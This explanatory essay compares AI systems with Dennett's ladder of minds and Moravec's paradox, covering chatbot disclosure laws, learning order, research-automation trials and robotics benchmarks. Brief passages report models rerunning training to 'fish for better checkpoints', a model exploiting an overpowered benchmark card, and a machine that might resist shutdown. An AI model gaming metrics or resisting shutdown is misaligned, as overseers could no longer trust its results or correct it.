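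Later results for text are similar. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to expose the machine. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games and wrong in 16. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players who had met a bot recognised it 60% of the time. Speech seems harder to fake, or did until recently. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

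### What the law requires

The European Union has gone some way towards Dennett's proposal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the main duty is that companies providing an AI system must make sure people who interact with it directly know that it is AI, unless this is already obvious. Article 50 also has rules on marking and labelling AI-generated content, the part closest to Dennett's watermark. *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* (Chen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The EU has also banned harmful manipulation and deception by AI since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview.

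California has two narrower laws. The first, in effect since 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The second, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, which companies design for continuing social relationships. The operator must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this at least every three hours.

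Dennett wanted it to be a crime to create a chatbot that can pass for a person, but none of these laws makes it one. They regulate what companies must tell people, and the EU punishes violations of Article 50 with fines. California's 2019 law doesn't cover a bot that pretends to be human to spread a rumour about a neighbour. Neither the EU nor California requires phones and computers to detect AI output and warn their users, and neither makes developers liable for every misuse of what they build.

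The laws are also weakest against the people most likely to deceive. Jones and Bergen needed only about a page of instructions to make a general model convincingly imitate a young person, and a swindler can do the same with a downloaded model and leave out the notice. Honest companies will comply, which should help people trust their chatbots. But if Freire and colleagues are right, even users who have read the notice may keep responding to the chatbot as if it had a human mind.

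## Whether language models climb the ladder of minds from the top

Chatbots pass for people mainly because they use language, and language comes last on Dennett's ladder. His Gregorian creatures add words to abilities they already have, such as learning by trial and reward. A language model starts with human writing, and its developers add learning by reward afterwards. This suggests that language models reverse the order, acquiring the products of culture first and the lower kinds of learning later or never.

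The idea combines three claims. The first is that models take in culture before they learn anything from their own trials. The second is that they have the top level without the lower abilities that support it in people. The third is that people discovered all the knowledge the models contain. Any of these could be true without the others. Someone who studied chess from books for a year before playing a game would have learned in an unusual order, but might still become a sound player and find a new opening.

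### Words before trials

Babies learn from the consequences of their actions several months before they understand their first words, and long before they speak. In experiments that the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier began in the 1960s, a ribbon joined a baby's ankle to a mobile above the cot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies of two or three months soon kicked much more.

Chatbots get these things in the opposite order. During pretraining, a model's predictions have no effect on what it sees next. Even if it gives a low probability to the word the writer used, the text continues as written. The model takes no actions, so it can't learn from their results. It produces its own answers only in reinforcement learning, when the developers score them and use the scores to adjust its weights.

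The claim about time is therefore true of the usual way of making a chatbot but not of AI in general, since KataGo learned Go by trial and reward in games against itself, without needing language. Developers of language models start with text because there is a lot of it and it is much easier to get than experience.

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, thinks this is the wrong place to start. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that language models learn what a person would say rather than what would happen. He thought they had no real goal, and that without one there is no way to tell a right action from a wrong one. He wanted systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions, as a squirrel does.

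Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied a few days later that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within an hour or so, which it can't have learned by trial and error; evolution prepared its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution", to give a network a useful starting point. He described the result as a ghost rather than an animal because it comes from imitating documents people left behind. He thought further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might remain as different from animals as planes are from birds.

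The zebra is a good answer to the complaint that models get too much ready-made. It doesn't answer Sutton's other complaint, that models don't keep learning from their own experience, because a foal keeps learning that way all its life.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take the comparison with evolution much further in *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), placing language models on the bottom level of Dennett's ladder. In their account, the candidates are all the possible settings of a network's weights, each update is a small mutation, and prediction errors provide the selection pressure that predators and hunger provide in nature. They treat training on human feedback as an additional filter, comparable to sexual selection. They also note that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to get through GPT-3's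 training text, which they consider closer to the timescale of evolution than to that of a childhood.

If they are right, language models don't climb the ladder from the top. A model is adapted to human writing as its environment, and living in an environment that people made doesn't put a creature at the top of the ladder. For example, a pigeon can be well adapted to nesting on window ledges without being an architect.

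The comparison works well for the finished product, since a model with fixed weights resembles a creature with fixed behaviour. It works less well for the training. Mutations are blind, whereas a training program calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the error and makes that change. In its simplest form, each update is

$$\Theta_{\text{new}} = \Theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla E(\Theta_{\text{old}})$$

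where $\Theta$ stands for the weights, $E$ is the error on the current batch of text, $\nabla E$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. There is some randomness in the starting weights and in which texts come up when, but there is no population of rival models from which training keeps the best.

Biologists used to distinguish selective processes from "instructive" ones, in which the surroundings directly shape the change. Godfrey-Smith points out that learning by correlation, which his Humean creatures can do, is instructive. He argues that an animal blind to reward could still usefully learn that one event predicts another. Pretraining is more like this kind of learning than like natural selection, because the model learns which tokens predict which others without acting.

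So language models start at the top of the ladder only in what they learn. The way they learn it resembles one of the simplest kinds of animal learning.

### What nesting would rule out

The claim about dependence needs a more exact statement, and Godfrey-Smith's idea of nesting supplies one. Two abilities are nested if every creature that has the higher one also has the lower one. Let $D$, $H$, $S$, $P$ and $G$ be the sets of creatures with Darwinian, Humean (correlation-learning), Skinnerian, Popperian and Gregorian abilities. If the whole ladder were nested, then

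$$G \subseteq P \subseteq S \subseteq H \subseteq D$$

Among animals, the evidence supports only part of the ladder. In the 2013 review of invertebrates that Godfrey-Smith uses, every group that learns by trial and reward also learns correlations. Spiders and wasps can learn correlations, but the review lists no demonstration that they learn by trial and reward.

The order of Dennett's ladder doesn't hold at the higher levels. Stingrays and red-footed tortoises can imitate others, but it is far from clear that any animal besides us can run experiments in its head. Godfrey-Smith therefore doesn't place learning from others above the Popperian level. A language model that learned from people but couldn't plan would be less strange than the ladder suggests, because some animals probably also learn from others without being able to plan, though on a small scale.

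What nobody has found in nature is a creature that uses language but can't learn from the consequences of its own actions. A base model seems to be exactly that. It has learned correlations, so it belongs in $H$, or at least has the machine equivalent. It has had no rewards, so it isn't in $S$. (No machine belongs in $D$ if $D$ requires natural selection, so the comparison is only interesting if design and training count as substitutes.)

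A base model can use words as a tool, which counts against the objection that it isn't in $G$ either. The objection is that a Gregorian creature uses words to get something done, such as writing a shopping list to avoid forgetting the milk, whereas a base model given a shopping list continues the list. But if someone gives the model a few worked examples with the steps written out, it will write out steps for the next problem and often solve one that it would get wrong by answering at once.

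Godfrey-Smith leaves open which of the nestings hold in principle and which happen to hold among animals. If a base model belongs in $G$, then the rule that Gregorian creatures are Skinnerian describes how animals evolved, not a requirement for every possible mind.

### A penthouse without the lower floors

The philosopher Keith Frankish thinks this dependence goes deeper. His *What are large language models doing?* (2024) adds a floor to Dennett's tower for people who use language to reason explicitly. They commit themselves to certain sentences as premises, draw conclusions and act on them. Someone might accept that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a certain brand of crackers contains it, conclude that she shouldn't eat the crackers, and leave them on the plate.

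Language models, Frankish argues, have the machinery for this and nothing to run it with. His argument has four steps.

1. Explicit reasoning involves decisions about which premises to accept, which goals to pursue, which method to use and whether to act on the result.
2. A reasoner ultimately has to make these decisions with more basic skills that are neither conscious nor put into words.
3. In people, these skills work in the light of the needs they have as living organisms.
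4. Language models have no such needs and, apart from a slender competence with language, no such skills.

He concludes that a language model is "a penthouse without the lower floors". It could not have evolved, but people were able to build it because they were fascinated by their own most impressive ability. Frankish reports that Dennett approved of this argument.

The second step is convincing. If a reasoner needed further explicit reasoning to choose each premise, that reasoning would need premises too, and the process would never begin. The fourth step is weaker, because it treats skills and needs as if they were missing together.

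Models do have skills below the level of words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, can't describe the way it adds. The 2026 proofs required picking out promising steps from an astronomical number of possible ones, and written reasoning can't do all of that, for the reason Frankish gives about people. In Hayles's account in *Modes of Cognition*, conscious thinking rests on faster processes that people aren't aware of, the lowest of which is very good at recognising patterns but poor at new problems. Neural networks are best at pattern recognition, so of the abilities at the lower levels, this may be the one that models lack least.

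Hayles also points out that every living thing has to sense its physical surroundings to survive, while the language models she describes have access only to what she calls a conceptual environment, built from human texts. Even a bacterium senses more of the liquid it swims in than a model does of the building that houses its computers.

Frankish is right that models have no needs like ours, but reasoning may not require them. An accountant can work out a client's tax correctly without caring about the refund, because the client supplies the goal. Frankish was writing about chatbots, which he thought only made moves in a conversation and put their conclusions to no further use. Agents now act on their conclusions by running code or sending an email, and they can finish a week's worth of software work. They couldn't do that if explicit reasoning were useless without needs of one's own.

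Having needs may matter more in situations the instructions don't cover. The accountant would probably refuse to forge a receipt, partly because she could lose her licence. Frankish thinks we could manage artificial minds if we gave them interests we could appeal to. He recommends starting with social robots that have needs and adding explicit reasoning last, though he doubts that anyone should build such minds. A machine with something to lose could have reasons to resist being switched off.

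### A 2026 agent, level by level

Agents in late 2026 have had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they closely match Dennett's description of a Skinnerian creature, except that this learning stops when the developers release the model. Frankish mentions the philosopher Anna Strasser's suggestion that models are Skinnerian during pretraining and are Darwinian again, with "frozen intelligence", by the time anyone chats with them. Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for the Skinnerian phase, since pretraining involves no actions to reward.

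Whether training counts as learning within a language model's lifetime depends on when that lifetime begins. If it begins with the random starting weights, the model learns its habits during training. If it begins at release, training is more like the evolution of the model's ancestors, and the model starts life with fixed habits. Nothing about the machine settles which description is correct, but the second is more useful to users because a chatbot's weights don't change when it makes a mistake.

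An agent can nevertheless learn within a task. If a program it runs returns an error message, the message goes into its context, and the next version of the program usually avoids that error. For Godfrey-Smith, trial-and-error learning requires a longer-lasting change in the animal's dispositions, so that it acts better the next time a similar situation comes up. An agent's correction lasts only as long as the text stays in its context, and its effect can fade even then, as the effect of Anthropic's reminders to Claude Mythos 5 did within a few turns.

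Stored notes are the usual remedy. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests how well they work by having a model play a wilderness board game repeatedly and letting it take notes. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, although their instructions encouraged them to learn from mistakes. Their scores stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21.

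That changed within months. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. A high score alone would be weaker evidence of learning from practice. Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* reports that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A model could find such a card by practising, but also by reading the card list carefully.

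Learning through notes reverses the order of dependence that Frankish describes. A rat needs no words to remember which lever gave it food, and people write diaries and lists to extend a memory that already works without them. An agent with fixed weights can carry a lesson from one task to the next only if the lesson is stored outside the weights, usually as a written note. Its ability to learn from experience after release therefore depends on how well it uses language. If its note is vague or mistaken, it has no other record of the lesson.

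Planning is harder to assess because people set different standards for it. Dennett sometimes required only that a Popperian creature use information about its surroundings to avoid trying things blindly. Godfrey-Smith objects that even learning by correlation would meet that standard. He thinks a Popperian creature must generate possible actions and then assess their consequences internally.

There is evidence that a language model can generate possible outputs internally before writing any of them. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the next line, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

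The assessing part is visible in the written reasoning of newer models, which often propose an approach, work out where it leads and abandon it before answering. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro doubt that this amounts to an internal model of the world. They have a point about some cases, since a chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash hasn't worked out that the car would be left behind. But models do imagine actions and reject them, and agents rely on this when they plan long software projects.

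Planning may also require a grasp of causes. Godfrey-Smith discusses an animal that sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. If it learns only the correlation, it will look for fruit on windy days, but if it understands the cause, it can shake the branch itself. New Caledonian crows failed an experiment with this structure, and two-year-old children passed it. A language model takes no actions during pretraining, but it can learn the results of people's actions from written accounts, which a crow cannot do.

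### Does a late addition count?

Language models acquired learning by trial and reward, memory across tasks and some planning after they acquired language. For the claim about dependence, this order matters less than whether the models' explicit reasoning now relies on the later additions. One way to test this is to compare models with and without each addition.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, so the model's tendency to re-examine its approach comes at least partly from trial and reward. How much is disputed. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved as many problems or more when given a large number of attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to produce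 good solutions that the base models could already produce, though later models have had much more of this training.

Go shows that late trials can do more than that. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In the second game it played a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. The move was excellent, and it showed that AlphaGo's trials had taken it beyond the culture it started from. But Sutton can also cite Go as evidence, because a year later AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to 0.

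Go programs can play millions of games quickly, and the rules determine who won. Few other activities are like this. Where trials are slow or results are hard to judge, starting from what people already know saves a great deal of trial and error, and adding learning from experience later may be the only practical order. This later learning should count as real if it changes what the model does in new situations. Reinforcement learning meets that standard, and note-taking has only recently begun to.

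### Copying and finding out

In *Science* in 2025, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural and social technologies, not intelligent agents in the making. Like writing, print and markets, they let people use information that others have gathered. Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, has long contrasted this with what children do. In an earlier study, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round bottom that can be traced. Children usually chose the teapot, and did so more often than the language models of 2023.

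A model of social learning by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Godfrey-Smith describes, shows why the difference between copying and finding out matters. Imagine a population in which some individuals learn by trial and the rest copy whoever is nearby. Suppose the right behaviour is worth $b$ and finding it by trial costs $c$. A learner always ends up with $b - c$. A copier pays nothing but benefits only if the behaviour it copies is still right, and the environment changes from time to time. Let $q(p)$ be the chance of this when a fraction $p$ of the population are copiers. The more copiers there are, the more often they copy one another's outdated habits, so $q$ falls as $p$ rises. Copiers spread until they do no better than learners, at the fraction $p^*$ where

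$$b\,q(p^*) = b - c$$

At that point everyone gets $b - c$, the same as if nobody copied. In this simple model, copying helps the copier while it is rare but leaves the population no better off in the end.

Real culture does much better than this because people copy selectively and improve on what they copy. But the model illustrates the risk of a technology that only transmits knowledge. If chatbots could only pass on what people had found out, and people stopped finding things out because asking a chatbot was easier, the chatbots' answers would gradually go out of date.

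The claim about sources is false in its strict form. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the other new proofs of 2026 did not exist until AI systems found them, in some cases with an expert's guidance. These systems may have recombined methods that people had invented, but most mathematicians do the same. Unlike a pretrained model, they could also test their ideas. A system that uses Lean to check each step can discover things that no text contains.

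Machine learning research is a harder test, because experiments take longer and luck affects the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent invention that the models could not have read about, a training method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. They then measured each new method's gain over the existing one as a share of SDPO's gain.

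| Model | Had it seen SDPO? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | No | No real gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably | Highest score, from a partial reconstruction of SDPO, but still below the original |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably | Tried SDPO, gave it up after several failed experiments, and fell short |

Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew. Sol and Fable 5 also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the network that happened to score well. This is generate and test, but unlike Lean's proof checking, the test is faulty because a run can score well by luck and be selected as an improvement.

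Astra and Fable 5.1 did not match SDPO easily, as they should have if models were good at transmitting what others had found and bad only at discovery. Owen and Bye conclude that models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as to come up with them. This conclusion fits neither the view that models are perfect copiers nor the view that they are independent discoverers.

Other evidence is mixed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. On a narrower task, training an image-recognition network as fast as possible, a Fable model introduced new ideas, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly adjusted existing settings,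 for example by cutting the number of passes through the training data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75.

The Epoch trial used only one invention, and it compared the models with a success that researchers had thought worth publishing. Most ideas for new training methods fail, whoever proposes them. Measuring how far behind the models were would require giving the same task and computing budget to several human researchers who had never heard of SDPO.

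## Moravec's paradox and the order in which machines acquire abilities

Children can see, grasp and walk years before they can follow a proof. Computers acquired these abilities in the opposite order. In 1956 a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic, when no machine could recognise a cup or cross a room. The inverted ladder is a claim about how language models learn, whereas Moravec's paradox is an older observation about which abilities machines of any kind acquire first.

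Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the idea its best-known form. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) describes it as "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. Others had discussed the same idea earlier, though not all of them accepted it. The encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox* quotes Allen Newell, who co-wrote the Logic Theorist and in 1983 described the idea as a myth that had grown up in the field.

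### Moravec's explanation

Moravec thought the pattern came from evolution. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract reasoning for perhaps a hundred thousand.
2. The longer selection works on an ability, the more elaborate and efficient the machinery behind it becomes.
3. The more elaborate the machinery, the harder it is for engineers to build something that does as well.
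4. So engineers should find it harder to make machines see and move than to make them reason.

Moravec's observation seems paradoxical because people judge difficulty by effort. Multiplying 17 by 24 takes effort and catching a ball doesn't, although the brain has to do far more to catch the ball. The brain's older machinery works without our awareness, so seeing is a good example of competence without comprehension. Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older knowledge supports it.

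The second premise has exceptions. Epoch AI points out that basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. One could reply that transmitting data is only a small part of animal communication.

The third premise is more doubtful, because it depends on how engineers work. In 1988 they mostly had to figure out how to do a task and write the instructions themselves, so the brain's elaborate machinery was a serious obstacle. Someone training a network to recognise faces needs enough pictures of faces, but doesn't need to know how the brain recognises them.

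### Three other explanations

One rival explanation is that machines learn what people have recorded. Books and web pages contain millions of worked calculations and legal arguments, but hardly anything on how to keep one's balance, since nobody learns that by reading. For a model trained on text, this explanation and Moravec's make the same prediction, because the old skills are the ones people can't put into words. Their predictions differ only when someone records an old skill in another way, such as on video.

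A second possibility is that machines improve fastest where a program can score their attempts. The program Lean can check a proof, and the rules of chess determine who won, but no simple program can check whether a shirt is folded neatly.

Others suspect that there is no pattern to explain. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't predict which problems will be easy. People mainly remember the surprising cases and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as comparing two numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

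| Explanation | What machines should find hard | What should make it easier |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the ability | Old abilities, however engineers go about it | Nothing quick |
| Records | Abilities that nobody has recorded | Recordings of people or robots doing the task |
| Scoring | Tasks that no program can check | A good simulator or automatic checker |
| Selective attention | No general pattern | More work on the neglected tasks |

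The history of computer vision counts against the age explanation. In 2015 a network from Microsoft named the objects in photographs with an error rate of 4.9%, slightly lower than the 5.1% of a trained person on the same test. AI systems took another decade to prove important new theorems. Recognising objects is a much older ability than proving theorems, but researchers had more than a million labelled photographs to train networks on. Moravec's defenders could fairly answer that naming an object is only a small part of seeing, and that a one-year-old knows much more about objects than their names.

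### What infants know about objects

Babies a few months old look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished, which suggests they expected it to still be there. Psychologists call this expectation object permanence. Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether models that take in pictures as well as text have basic knowledge of this kind in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024). They wrote 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. In one type of question, a ball goes under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to identify where the ball is.

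They sorted the abilities into early, middle and late, following the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of childhood. They then tested 230 models, each with 11 kinds of prompt, and rotated the order of the answers so that a model couldn't gain by favouring the first. The table gives some of the scores for people and for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
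|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86% | 87% | 79% |
| Object permanence | Early | 88% | 53% | 57% |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92% | 59% | 75% |
| Working out what someone else can see | Middle | 92% | 43% | 55% |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Using tools | Late | 92% | 97% | 98% |

Both models did best on the late abilities, as Moravec would have expected. If age alone determined performance, they should also have done clearly worst on the early abilities, but neither did. Averaged over all 12 abilities, GPT-4o was 13 points behind people on the early ones, 29 behind on the middle ones and less than one behind on the late ones. For o1, the figures were 14 behind, 15 behind and 3 ahead.

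The sorting is also open to question. Li and colleagues class understanding what others want as a late ability, but in the 1990s the psychologist Amanda Woodward found that six-month-olds already notice which object a hand is reaching for. Moving that ability to the early group would weaken the pattern. The records explanation fits the scores better, because people often write about what tools are for and what others want, but seldom about what is visible from the other side of a table.

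Increasing model size improved scores on seven of the nine early and middle abilities much less than on the late ones, and larger models were worse at working out what someone else can see. Extended reasoning made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities. But a prompt that described the relevant concept raised accuracy by more than 6%, so apparently some of the knowledge was already in the models and the prompt helped bring it out.

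Li and colleagues also paired 45 of the questions with altered versions that reversed the right answer. For example, a bridge in a photograph seems to narrow with distance, but someone who understands perspective knows that it doesn't. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, much like the models that looked for a trick in an ordinary question. People did about equally well on both.

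These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Some newer evidence comes from a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which a language model controls a real two-armed robot. One task is to find a marker pen hidden by another object. Another is to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, which babies can do by about their first birthday. According to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did noticeably better on both tasks than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier.

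### The order of words, and how many it takes

Children and language models also learn words in different orders. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen recorded when several small models became able to predict each of more than 600 words that young children learn. Word frequency affected the order of learning far more in the models than it does in children. A child's first words are usually things like "ball" and "dog", although "the" is much more common than either. The models first learned how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which. Children tend to learn words earlier when they name things that can be seen and touched, but the models showed no such tendency, as one would expect of learners that can't see or touch anything.

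The order in which language models learn partly resembles the order in which children do. Both were slower to learn words that occur in long sentences. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues trained 48 small models from scratch and compared their progress in grammar with the speech of 54 children. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order that partly matched the children's, but they improved on every skill from the start of training, including those they mastered last.

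All these models were tiny by today's standards. The amount of text that current models need is itself a large difference from children. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary a lot, but 10 million words a year is generous, which makes 100 million by the age of ten. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, the ratio is

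$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{10^{8}} \approx 110{,}000$$

So the model is trained on over 100,000 words for each one the child hears. If the child hears only 5 million words a year, the ratio doubles.

The comparison looks different if we count what the child sees. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has pointed out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, then

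$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

The estimated amount of data from a child's optic nerves is about twice the size of Llama 3's training text, at four bytes per token. The optic nerve figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and much of what a child sees is the same room again. Still, the child gets an enormous amount of data about objects and movement and very little text, while the model gets the reverse. If the records explanation is right, each will be good at different things.

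### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid robot called Apollo 2. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time.

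Brackets are rigid, and the robot repeated one task while a second model tracked its progress. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line. If the 96% success rate refers to single brackets, the robot would get a set of ten entirely right only about two-thirds of the time, since $0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$.

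A robot's dexterity can be uneven. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the company's previous model, from July, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. These are practically the same skill to a person, but screwing the bulb in is harder for a robot, presumably because it has to line up the thread first.

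General language models can also control robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. It practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of these 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

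Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All the models walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But across 90 episodes they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

These results don't fit Moravec's explanation well. Walking on legs is hundreds of millions of years older than playing the piano, yet the models were reliable at walking. The scoring explanation fits the results better. Engineers commonly teach robots to walk by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a program can easily detect whether the robot has fallen over, and the robot can fall millions of times without breaking. Cloth and the way an object slips between fingers are much harder to simulate accurately.

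However, a language model may not deserve much of the credit for walking. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this division of labour. It lets GPT Astra run a humanoid in a kitchen it has never seen by choosing from ready-made skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers. When asked to bring medicine that was out of view, the system used stored images to find it. In Frankish's terms, the trained controllers and ready-made skills are some of the lower floors, which engineers have built under the penthouse.

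Simulated tasks are also easier because nothing wears out and the cameras stay clean. XDOF's test uses real robots and repeats each of its 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

Another set of tests, RoboColiseum, helps to separate knowing about objects from handling them. The Chinese outlet 新智元 describes the simulation in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Four language models scored higher than programs built specially for robots on following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four did worse than the best specialised program at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring. In one task, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that it couldn't lift it. Once someone told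 it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Its training text surely included the fact that pots have handles, but the model didn't use that knowledge until prompted.

In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it, much like Fabre's wasp.

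### Are touch data missing?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped formulate the paradox in the 1980s, has a more specific version of the records explanation. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, however much investors spend. His main reason, according to Fortune (2025), is that the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, concentrated towards the fingertips. Researchers have collected speech and image data for decades, but not touch data.

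Brooks also thinks people misunderstand why earlier systems succeeded. Robotics and Automation News (2025) summarises his view that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all depended on engineers first working out how to prepare the raw data. Nobody has done this for touch, and he wrote that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data".

Some later developments count against Moravec. The designer of a set of household challenges for humanoid robots says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had expected two of them, inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. Robots at the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras. To teach a robot such a task, someone operates it by remote control hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings.

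This supports the records explanation in general, because a machine could learn the skill once someone had recorded it. It is a problem for Brooks's claim that the records must include touch, but a camera could see everything that mattered in both tasks, and the robots had hundreds of demonstrations of each. A fairer test of his claim would be finding a key in a coat pocket or tightening a nut behind a pipe, because people do these things by feel and more video wouldn't obviously help.

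### Reversed, uneven or closing?

The order in which machines have acquired abilities is better described as uneven than as reversed. Some pairs of tasks make it look reversed. For example, AI systems were finding new mathematical proofs while language models still couldn't get a simulated robot to load a washing machine. But machines could name the objects in a photograph before they could write a decent essay, and robots could walk before AI systems made important discoveries in mathematics.

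Of the four explanations, the evolutionary age of an ability is the weakest as a direct cause. It may still matter indirectly, because people can't describe what they do without awareness, so they leave it out of the text models learn from. Recordings and automatic scoring together explain more. Recordings helped with pictures and keys, and automatic scoring helped with walking and proofs. For the tasks that remain hardest, such as handling laundry, engineers have neither good recordings nor a good simulator.

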